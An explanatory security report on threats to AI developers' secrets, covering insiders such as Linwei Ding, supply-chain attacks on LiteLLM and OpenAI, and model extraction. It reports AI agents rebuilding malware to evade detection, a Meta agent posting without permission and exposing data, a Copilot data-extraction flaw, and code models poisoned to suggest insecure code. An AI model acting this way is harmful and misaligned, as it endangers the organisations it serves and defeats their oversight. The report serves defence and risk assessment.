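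The state has more time and less to fear from the courts. It can help a promising student become a strong candidate for a job at Osier, or break into a supplier that serves many AI companies at once. It can also do everything a weaker attacker can, and will use an exposed password if it finds one. Questioning the model drops to fifth place because it yields only an imitation of the model the state wants.

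Small changes in the answers would reorder both lists. If the state wanted only the method, it would need just one recruited researcher and would have little reason to attack the servers that hold the weights. If a manager at the rival were prepared to break the law, bribery would move up from last place. If Osier were one of the few targets a leading state cares about most, it would face an OC5 operation, and ordinary good security practice would have almost no chance of stopping it.

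### Attackers with AI agents

RAND defined the grades in terms of human labour, and AI agents can now do some of that labour. Two related RAND studies show how quickly this changed. In the first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), 157 people attempted a set of hacking challenges, half of them with access to AI chatbots from 2025. The chatbots made little difference. Novices' completion rate on the easiest challenge was 18 percentage points higher with AI, but the effects were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI.

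The second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), tested agents, which can run commands themselves, on the same challenges. It reported that models available to the public in April 2026 solved every challenge, each in under an hour. The whole set cost less than $20, or 2% of an OC1 attacker's budget. The researchers' instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in mainly when a process got stuck. The challenges had no defenders watching for an intruder, so they were easier than a well-run company's network.

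Evidence from real attacks supports this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political activist, several criminals and a state spy who each used the company's models to attack many victims. Anthropic says campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One group of criminals used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The spy, whom Anthropic links to Russia, had AI agents test and rebuild the malware until security products could no longer detect it. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they show what attackers can do but not how often they do it.

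Google's threat researchers have seen similar operations. In one six-hour campaign to steal credentials, an agent scanned for weaknesses, fixed technical problems and switched network addresses without constant supervision, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*.

Agents may also lower the cost of *zero-days*, which are software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. RAND puts their market price at $10,000 to $2.5 million, so an OC2 attacker's whole budget would buy only the cheapest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that leading agents can now find new flaws on their own, so an attacker may not have to buy one.

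The definitions can still apply, because RAND defines each grade by comparison. An operation belongs in OC3 if it is about as capable as ten experienced professionals with $1 million, whoever or whatever does the work. One person whose agents match those ten belongs in OC3 too. But an attacker's headcount and budget are no longer good guides to the grade. Skill has become a poor guide as well. Anthropic says that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, and that dangerous attackers increasingly stand out by the software they build around the model to link the stages of an attack.

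Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and found that AI did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and their models reflect the AI systems of 2025.

The gains are also uneven across the 44 routes. Agents can scan networks, write malware, sort stolen files and compose convincing emails. They can't give a criminal the power to search luggage at a border, and they can't take a job in Osier's office and win its researchers' trust. Osier would be prudent to assume that an attacker with an OC2 budget can do OC3 work on the digital routes, and to leave the grades for most of the human and physical routes roughly unchanged.

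Insiders are the exception. RAND assumed that an employee who turns against the company has far less technical skill than a crime syndicate, which is partly why its combined OC3 attacker seemed artificial. A researcher with a capable AI agent could have an insider's access and much of a syndicate's skill.

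## Infiltration through employees, recruits and conversation

A developer's staff can give away its secrets without breaking in, because they already have access. They differ in whether and when they decided to pass on information. A *planted candidate* applies for the job in order to reach the secrets. A *recruited or coerced employee* joins honestly and later agrees to work for an outsider, for money, out of conviction or from fear. A *self-starting thief* copies material on their own initiative and looks for a use for it. A *departing employee* takes material to their next job. An *unwitting source* reveals information in conversation without knowing that the listener is collecting it.

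| Kind of source | What they can carry away | Signs they leave | Public evidence at AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted candidate | Whatever the job gives access to, for as long as it lasts | A false identity, if they use one; otherwise very few | Fraudulent hires at technology companies, one of them for an AI team; no publicly proven plant at a leading laboratory |
| Recruited or coerced employee | Files, and answers to questions the recruiter thinks of later | Unexplained money or travel, searches outside their own work | Official warnings; proven cases in other industries |
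| Self-starting thief | Files in bulk | Copying, an undeclared second job | A conviction for theft from Google |
| Departing employee | Recent files and everything they remember | Copying shortly before resigning | A guilty plea over Google's self-driving cars; several lawsuits |
| Unwitting source | Ideas, plans, which experiments failed | None on the company's systems | Expert opinion and very little else |

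The sources that leave the fewest traces also have the fewest documented cases, which may be because they are rare or just because they are hard to catch.

### Impostors and planted candidates

North Korea runs the best-documented programme of fraudulent hiring. Its workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, and accomplices in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them online so that the workers seem to be in the country. One accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, helped such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

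In 2024 one of these workers got a job on an internal AI team at KnowBe4, a firm that trains other companies' staff to resist scams. The applicant used a real American's identity and an altered stock photograph, and passed a background check and four video interviews. KnowBe4 found out because the new laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. The firm says it lost no data.

These workers mostly want the wages, but the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' code to personal accounts and demanded a ransom for it. That June, US prosecutors described a scheme in which an overseas worker accessed export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment.

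A false identity can evidently survive ordinary remote hiring. It would be harder to maintain in a research job at a leading laboratory, where candidates have published papers and former supervisors, and usually meet their colleagues in person. A state that wanted someone there would do better to send a real researcher under their own name. A background check would find nothing forged, and the researcher would look like any other good hire until they started copying files, and perhaps even then. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.

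### Recruitment and pressure

In October 2021 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center named AI as one of five fields that most needed protection, and listed talent-recruitment programmes among the means by which China acquires foreign technology. These programmes offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds or laboratory space for bringing their knowledge to China. Many are openly advertised, and joining one isn't espionage in itself. The danger to an employer is that an employee may have undisclosed obligations to a programme.

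There appears to be no proven public case of a state recruiting a researcher at a leading AI developer. The nearest equivalent is the case of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager whom a federal jury convicted in 2022 of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had accepted a luxury watch and large payments, and had looked up private information about the kingdom's critics.

An employee recruited as an informant can answer a rival's questions, as a researcher hired away can, but still works at the developer and can look up what they don't know. They may never need to copy anything or open a document they don't already need for their job.

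### Linwei Ding at Google

The fullest public record of an insider at an AI developer concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. Ding worked on software that helps graphics chips (GPUs) run AI workloads efficiently, and was authorised to access confidential designs. Many of the known details come from the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which gives the prosecution's version. The jury that later convicted Ding did not have to accept every detail.

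The files Ding took covered the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. They did not include the models themselves, so nobody could use them to run Gemini, Google's language model. But prosecutors told the jury that the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

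Prosecutors' count of the files rose from more than 500 in March 2024 to more than 1,000 in February 2025. A later total was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government claimed that 105 of them, about 8%, contained trade secrets.

Ding copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. He uploaded an average of about 25 documents a week from 21 May 2022 until the following spring. At 3 kilobytes a page, the text of all 14,000 pages comes to about 42 megabytes, though PDFs with diagrams would be larger. Sending 42 megabytes takes less than a minute at a megabyte a second. A cap on outgoing data low enough to prevent this would also have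 kept most engineers from working.

**Ties to Chinese companies.** In June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, showing that it had offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. From late October, while still employed by Google, Ding spent nearly five months in China and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded a second company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, accepted Zhisuan in return for a 7% stake. A Zhisuan document included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform.

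The order of events makes Ding look more like a thief acting on his own initiative than a recruit, although talks with Rongshu may have begun before the emails. Prosecutors also told the jury that Ding would upload more of Google's documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports.

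Google missed this despite having most of the usual protections. It logged file transfers, restricted network access for staff travelling in China, and compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in. Ding got round some of these with help from a colleague, one of Ding's former interns. On three days in December 2023, while Ding was in China, the colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to their building.

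That month Google noticed Ding uploading files from China to another personal account. On 8 December Ding told an investigator that the files were meant as evidence of work done at Google and signed a statement that all copies were gone, but did not mention the earlier uploads or either company. Later in December Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to a personal computer, according to trial evidence summarised in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Ding then resigned, with a one-way ticket to Beijing already booked.

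On about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. The company searched Ding's past activity only then, and found the uploads 19 months after the first. The evidence had been in Google's logs all along, and the investigator had a good reason to check them on 8 December, but Google apparently relied on the signed statement instead.

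At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't legally trade secrets because Google hadn't taken reasonable care to protect them. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, and that some carried no confidentiality notice. They also said that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The jury rejected this defence after three hours, and on 29 January 2026 it found Ding guilty on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Wide access is still a security risk even when a jury accepts that a company took reasonable care, because anyone who can open a document could copy it.

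The espionage counts did not survive to sentencing. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. When Ding tried to have the charges dismissed, the judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled that the government didn't need to have ordered the theft. The problem was that Ding had finished uploading by spring 2023, while the evidence of plans to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September to December. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what Ding did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that the December download was part of the same crime, but Chhabria said they had not presented it to the jury that way.

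On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and left the theft convictions in place. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that there was no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to officials. The judge wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had later developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". In a June order on the thefts, Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

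On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years.

Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related firms, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from the theft. The Chinese commerce ministry objected and said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

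So the courts have established a large theft by an employee who wanted to start a company. They have not established that China planted, recruited or directed Ding, and there is no public proof that anyone built anything from the files. Chhabria called the conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That should not reassure other developers, because the theft went undetected for a year and a half at one of the world's best-equipped technology companies.

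### Leaving for a rival

Ding was also about to leave his job, and most of the other public cases involve departing employees. The best known is Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on Google's self-driving cars, who downloaded internal files before leaving in 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to one count of stealing a trade secret. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he began serving the sentence.

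The claims in more recent disputes are still allegations. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, and its lawyers have since claimed that Chang Liu, an engineer who moved from Apple to OpenAI in January 2026, used an Apple-issued laptop to download a "highly confidential" circuit design and then loaded it into simulation software (Wright, 2026, *Apple Claims Former Employee Stole Trade Secrets for OpenAI*). OpenAI gave the laptop to investigators six weeks after the suit began. The design concerns hardware rather than AI models, but the case shows that AI developers can be accused of benefiting from theft as well as being victims of it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also sued over departing staff.

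Departing employees usually know which files matter, and handing over their work gives them an innocent reason to look at many of them in their last weeks. A burst of copying just before a resignation is the most useful sign of theft, but checking for one would have missed most of Ding's uploads, which ended months before he resigned.

### Conversation as a way in

Elicitation doesn't produce even that sign, because a chat over dinner isn't logged. Participants in RAND's workshop ranked casual conversation among their greatest worries. Their ranking is a professional judgement, but it may be the best evidence anyone can get.

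A case from aviation shows how recruitment can develop. In 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation, which makes jet engines, accepted an invitation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, with expenses and a fee. One of the hosts was Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security using a false name. By the time Xu asked for particular technical documents, the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and an American jury convicted him in 2021. If the FBI hadn't stepped in, the engineer might have gone from unwitting source to recruit without a clear moment when that changed.

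An AI researcher at a conference is in a similar position. The paper on the poster is public, so people naturally ask about what it leaves out, such as whether the method still worked on a bigger model and what else the team tried. Even a refusal can be informative if the researcher answered the previous question freely. Suppose a rival is considering four training methods, and testing each would cost $5 million. If it learns over coffee that the leading laboratory has abandoned two of them, it can save $10 million, even though it hasn't learned a new method. The researcher may not think of a failed experiment as a secret.

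Job interviews create stronger pressure to talk. A candidate wants to impress, and the obvious way is to describe the hardest problem they have solved, which is likely to be confidential. The interviewer can ask reasonable follow-up questions, and the company learns the answers whether or not it makes an offer. It can also interview several people from the same team and combine their answers. A candidate can gather information too, by asking what the team is working on and why it needs another person. Most interviews are honest, but an outsider may be unable to tell which are not.

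### What a researcher may remember

Departing researchers cannot give back what they have learned. Forbidding them to use anything they learned at work would bar them from their profession, but letting them use everything they remember would leave a developer's smallest and most portable secrets unprotected. Most people would accept a rule in between, which lets researchers use their general skill but not the company's particular secrets. In AI, however, the two are hard to separate.

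The Olmo team found that their larger model could use a learning rate twice as high as the smaller one. If a commercial laboratory had found this and kept it private, a researcher who moved to a rival might recite the exact number, which looks like passing on a secret. The researcher might instead say that large models tolerate higher rates than people expect, or say nothing and start the first experiment at a higher rate than anyone else would have chosen. That last choice looks like good judgement, but it gives the rival much the same benefit.

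One possible test is whether a competent outsider would have known the information. This protects the laboratory well, but it covers nearly everything that makes an experienced researcher worth hiring. Another test is whether the person took something they could not have reproduced from memory. This is much easier to apply, and the prosecutor in the Ding case appealed to a similar idea when she told the jury that Ding "wanted more from himself than what his knowledge and experience could get him". Nobody could claim to have memorized the 14,000 pages in that case. But this test does not protect ideas short enough to remember, and those may be the valuable ones.

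Ding told investors that only ten people in the world could replicate Google's AI supercomputers, Ding among them. If that was anywhere near true, Ding could have left with no files and still offered Zhisuan a good part of what Google knew. The files mostly added detail and saved time. A developer can reasonably ask a departing colleague not to repeat specific settings, unreleased results and plans. It can't expect them to forget which approaches failed, and it would be sensible to assume that this knowledge leaves with them. (The law draws its own line, and draws it differently from place to place.)

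### Suspicion by nationality

Much of the official concern is about China, and many AI researchers are Chinese. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Critics object that warnings about Chinese espionage cast suspicion on all of these researchers.

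They can point to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases in late 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of those charged had been convicted by then, though some cases were still open. Many of the charges against academics concerned paperwork rather than spying. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was tried over NASA grants, and the judge acquitted Hu because there was no evidence that Hu intended to deceive the agency. Hu's lawyer blamed a directive to seek out Chinese espionage, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*.

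The prosecutions also affect many researchers who were never charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States in 2021 and 2022, and reported in 2023 that 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and many who think about leaving will stay. Even if the true figures are half as large, a developer that depends on these researchers could lose more if they left than it would from theft.

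The reply is that the concern is about governments rather than ancestry. A state can pressure its citizens by threatening their relatives at home, which it can't easily do to anyone else, and China's talent programmes seek out people with Chinese ties. Ding applied to one. His case gives some support to each side. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reported that in April 2025 Judge Chhabria spoke of a nagging feeling that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. He later upheld the theft convictions and rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

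The point about pressure is right, but it justifies much less than general suspicion. Imagine a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, 380 of them from Chinese universities, and suppose that it has five thieves who all belong to that group. Almost 99% of the people it would be watching are innocent, and the real number of thieves is probably lower. It would also miss people like Levandowski and Abouammo, or the Israeli citizen in Arizona who pleaded guilty to a conspiracy to steal chip designs, as told in The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. Ding's uploads, undeclared companies and borrowed badge scans were far better grounds for suspicion than a passport, and a company can look for all of them in every employee. (Which controls work best is a question about the developer's wider security.)

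Suspicion can also deprive a developer of its best source of warnings. An employee whose family is under pressure in their home country will report the pressure only if they expect to be helped rather than fired. The GE engineer whose cooperation led to Xu's arrest was born in China.

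## Infiltration through software, suppliers and AI tools

Many people who have never worked for an AI developer can still get close to its secrets. Its engineers build on open-source code written by strangers, keep their work on rented servers and send data to contractors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company with perfect internal security can still be vulnerable through what it relies on, including cloud hosts, chat and document services, consultants, and even security tools that can read the company's code.

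| Way in | What it gives access to | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source packages | Any machine that runs them, and the keys stored there | Several attacks in 2026, one of which reached OpenAI |
| Cloud, chat and code-hosting services | Code, documents and conversations | Breaches that exposed hundreds of customers at once, none identified as an AI developer |
| Data-labelling and evaluation contractors | Task instructions, datasets, sometimes unreleased models | A confirmed breach at one large contractor; its customers' losses unconfirmed |
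| Hardware makers and shippers | Servers and network equipment before they arrive | Reported state operations against other targets |
| Internal AI tools | Whatever their permissions allow | One break-in and one accident; leaks of private code shown in research |
| Outside training data | What the model learns | Research only |

Infiltration through hardware is mostly an option for states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2015 reporting that the US National Security Agency intercepted network devices on their way to Syria's state telecoms company, added surveillance software and sent them on. Software is a much easier way in, because anyone can publish it and the victims install it themselves.

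### How one supplier leads to the next

A *package* is code that programmers download instead of writing it themselves. Most packages use other packages, so an engineer who installs one may be trusting dozens of authors. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use models from many AI companies through a single interface. Programs that use it usually hold the keys to their owners' accounts with those companies, which makes LiteLLM attractive to thieves.

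In March 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). LiteLLM's automatic build system installed a version of Trivy that the group had tampered with, and malicious code ended up in two LiteLLM releases, which were online for 40 minutes. The security firm CloudSEK estimates that the releases reached 2,500 organisations, but it reconstructed this figure and says the number needs independent checking. Some of those organisations will have lost nothing.

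The malicious code collected credentials such as passwords and access keys. With these, a thief can log in to a code repository or chat service as an employee, read whatever that employee can read, and look for more keys. The thief may need only two or three logins to reach confidential research, and each login looks legitimate.

A thief can save time by attacking a company that hosts other companies' data. Anthropic describes criminals who breached one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. The criminals used AI agents for nearly all the work.

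### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A contractor like this can hold instructions to experts that show what a customer wants its next model to do better, and marking schemes that show what the customer considers a good answer. A rival that read these would learn where the customer was investing and could commission similar data from similar experts.

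Mercor has confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the March attack on LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's source code and database records, and posted samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan reports that the gang claimed as much as four terabytes, while The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about the gang, and it wasn't clear how the gang got the data.

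Nobody has publicly confirmed that the breach exposed AI developers' methods. Nolan describes unconfirmed reports that it exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. According to DigitalToday, OpenAI said that no user data had leaked and that it was investigating whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. Both companies evidently thought a serious loss was possible.

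### Two devices at OpenAI

On 11 May 2026, the group TeamPCP released 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. Two OpenAI employees' devices downloaded an infected package.

OpenAI gave its account two days later, in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The malware reached some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open and stole a limited number of credentials. OpenAI says the attackers took no other information or code from the repositories. It found no evidence that they had reached customer data or intellectual property, altered its software, or used the stolen credentials.

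The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company decided to replace them as a precaution, so everyone using its Mac apps had to update within a month.

OpenAI brought in outside investigators and gave a specific account of the breach, though any company has an interest in playing down its own breach. The loss was probably small partly because the malware searched for credentials. If the attackers had wanted research, and the two employees had been able to open it, the same access might have been enough to steal a training method.

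OpenAI had already started rolling out a setting that makes devices wait before installing newly published packages, but it hadn't yet reached these two devices.

### Leaks without an intruder

Developers sometimes publish their own secrets by mistake. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that accidentally included a debugging file. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the program's full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Within hours, people had copied the code and were studying it in public.

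The leak exposed the *harness*, the software around the model that gives it instructions, connects it to other tools and limits what it does. It did not include the weights of any model, and Anthropic says it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harnesses as algorithmic insights, so competitors gained some know-how. But outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code, and Axios considers the product plans in the leak more newsworthy. The code contained dozens of features that looked finished but weren't yet available, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is away.

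Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The distinction is fair, because nobody had infiltrated the company, its tools or its suppliers. All of Anthropic's rivals could get the code on the same day, and Anthropic knew exactly what they had, whereas after an infiltration a single rival may have the material without the developer knowing that anything was taken.

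The remedies also differ, because restricting who can open a file won't help if the company then publishes it. A developer also needs to check the contents of every release before it goes out. These checks take a little time and cause some false alarms. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the source code of an early version of Claude Code had leaked in February 2025. Days before the second leak, Anthropic had also left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model. An outside security researcher thought someone had bypassed the release checks. Anthropic denied this, but if the checks were working normally, they were too weak.

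An accidental leak can also give an intruder a way in. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 27 May 2026 LiteLLM's staff published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. They quickly removed the file and noted that they needed to cancel its keys, but they never cancelled the master key. An attacker used it four and a half months later. The tool held a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's code repositories, which gave the attacker control of all of them. The attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM on 21 October.

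LiteLLM normally requires a special account, tied to a device in its office, to approve each release. It had relaxed this rule that week to publish more often, although Wang notes that an attacker with the owner's token could have switched the rule off anyway.

The malicious version was online for about two hours, and people or automated systems downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Five days later, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. The attacker soon began testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run. This suggests that the aim was free use of AI at the victims' expense rather than anyone's research. (Distillers also use stolen access of this kind.)

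### AI assistants that can see more than their users

An internal AI tool can pass secrets between teams with no attacker involved. Suppose Osier, the invented developer from the earlier example, prevents its data team and training team from opening each other's documents. It then introduces a coding assistant and, for convenience, lets the assistant's account read everything.

Suppose an engineer on the data team asks the company's AI assistant why the latest model needed so little compute. The assistant searches the company's files, finds the training team's notes on its secret method and summarises them. The engineer has broken no rule and may not realise that the answer is confidential. The log shows only that the assistant's account opened a file, which it does thousands of times a day. Anyone who had taken over the engineer's account could get the same answer.

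The problem is harder to fix if Osier has trained the assistant on its confidential documents. The assistant's suggestions can then include details from those documents without a file search, so there is no file permission to check.

The published evidence for this kind of leak comes mainly from research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant, that let attackers extract code and passwords from private repositories. Researchers demonstrated the flaw in 2025. LiteLLM's agent tool did have far more access than it needed, but an outsider exploited that access.

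A similar-sounding incident at Meta began when an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. An employee followed the flawed advice, and for over two hours engineers could see large amounts of company and user data that they weren't authorised to see. Meta confirmed the incident to Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, and said that the data hadn't left the company, according to SecurityBrief Asia. This incident worked differently because the agent itself hadn't fetched anything that its user couldn't open.

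There appears to be no well-documented public case of an AI assistant at an AI developer revealing one team's secrets to another. Such leaks would be hard to notice, though, because they would look like ordinary use.

### Poisoned training data

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list poisoned training data, which is a reasonable worry because outsiders write much of what a model learns from. Developers also use their own models internally, and those models may have access to confidential code.

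Besides Anthropic's experiment with hidden triggers, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2021 study of models that complete programmers' code. Researchers added specially written files to the training data, and the models then suggested insecure code in particular contexts. The models' overall accuracy didn't suffer, so an ordinary quality test would not have revealed the tampering.

To steal an insight this way, an attacker would also need the planted material to survive the developer's filtering and all later training. The finished model would need access to the secret, the trigger would have to occur, and the copy would have to end up somewhere the attacker could read it. The experiments cover only the early steps, and no one is known to have completed them all. A developer can reasonably give this route a low priority, especially since limiting what internal models can read would also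 make it much less likely to work.

### What helps, and what it costs

With *dependency auditing*, staff review every outside package before anyone can use it in important work. If Osier used 800 packages and each review took two hours, the first round would take 1,600 hours, most of a year's work for one person. Updates would also need review.

Auditors can also miss things. The malware in the TanStack attack could reportedly produce valid certificates of origin for malicious packages, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages*, so checking where a package came from isn't enough. Scanning tools can help, but attackers can compromise them too, as they did with Trivy, and each one a developer adds is another supplier to trust.

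*Version pinning* takes less work. The developer fixes each package at a version it has checked until someone decides to update it. This would probably have stopped LiteLLM's build system from installing the tampered version of Trivy. Waiting a few days before installing a new release has a similar effect. The malicious LiteLLM releases were online for 40 minutes in March and about two hours in October, so a three-day wait would have avoided them all.

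Many users may already take such precautions. In March the security firm Snyk said people typically downloaded LiteLLM millions of times a day. Even two million a day would mean about 167,000 downloads in two hours, more than three times as many as the malicious October release had.

Waiting to install updates also delays genuine security fixes, and attackers often exploit flaws that the vendor has already fixed. A developer that waits therefore needs a quick way to approve urgent updates, and someone who can tell which ones are real. It also relies on other people to install the new version first and find any malware.

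*Separate environments* keep unfamiliar code away from confidential work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend downloading unknown code only to a system that holds no sensitive files, because some flaws let malicious code run as soon as it arrives. This inconveniences researchers, who often try out other people's published code and want to test it on their private models and data. They have to use non-sensitive substitutes for those models and data or wait for a review, and the developer has to pay for extra machines.

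Contractors should see only what they need for their task. A developer can withhold the purpose of the work and the name of the model, and divide a project between several firms. But experts who don't know what their answers are for will probably write worse ones, and the developer's staff must spend more time checking them.

Dividing the work among contractors also makes a breach more likely, although each breach exposes less. If every contractor has a 5% chance of a breach each year, a developer with one contractor has a 5% chance of losing everything that contractor holds. With four, it has a 19% chance of at least one breach (1 − 0.95⁴), but each breach exposes only a quarter of the material. Dividing the work protects large datasets well but methods less well, since a quarter of the instructions may reveal the idea.

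Monitoring contractors closely also has drawbacks. Lawsuits against Mercor allege that it monitored its contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor disputes the claims.

The obvious rule for assistants is that they should be able to read only what the person asking can read. Under that rule, Osier's engineer would have got a less helpful answer, or none. The rule makes assistants worse at questions that involve several teams' work, which are often the ones people most need help with. If a developer trains a model on confidential documents, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would keep that model within the same security boundary as the documents. A company with several separate research teams might then have to train and run a model for each team.

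Agent tools need narrow permissions as well. If LiteLLM had given its tool an account that could only propose changes to a few repositories, the leaked key would have been much less useful. Narrow accounts take longer to set up, and agents will sometimes stop halfway through a job because they lack a permission.

At their second-highest level of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also bar anyone working with sensitive insights from using coding assistants that run on another company's servers. A leading laboratory can use its own model instead, so it loses little. A smaller developer without a good coding model would have to run someone else's on its own machines, and might have to settle for a weaker one.

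## Recovering a model's parameters and design from its answers

A rival with no insider at a developer and no access through its suppliers can still open an account and question the developer's model. Each answer depends on the model's weights, so it reveals a little about them. For some simple models, a handful of answers is enough to calculate all the weights. Answers from large language models reveal much less, although researchers have recovered one layer of some commercial models.

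### What counts as a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguished three goals an attacker might have. Here, O(x) is the target's answer to an input x, and C(x) is the copy's answer.

- *Functional equivalence* means that C(x) = O(x) for every possible input.
- *Fidelity* is the probability that C(x) and O(x) match when x comes from a chosen range of inputs, such as customers' ordinary questions.
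- *Task accuracy* is the probability that C(x) is correct, whatever the target's answer was.

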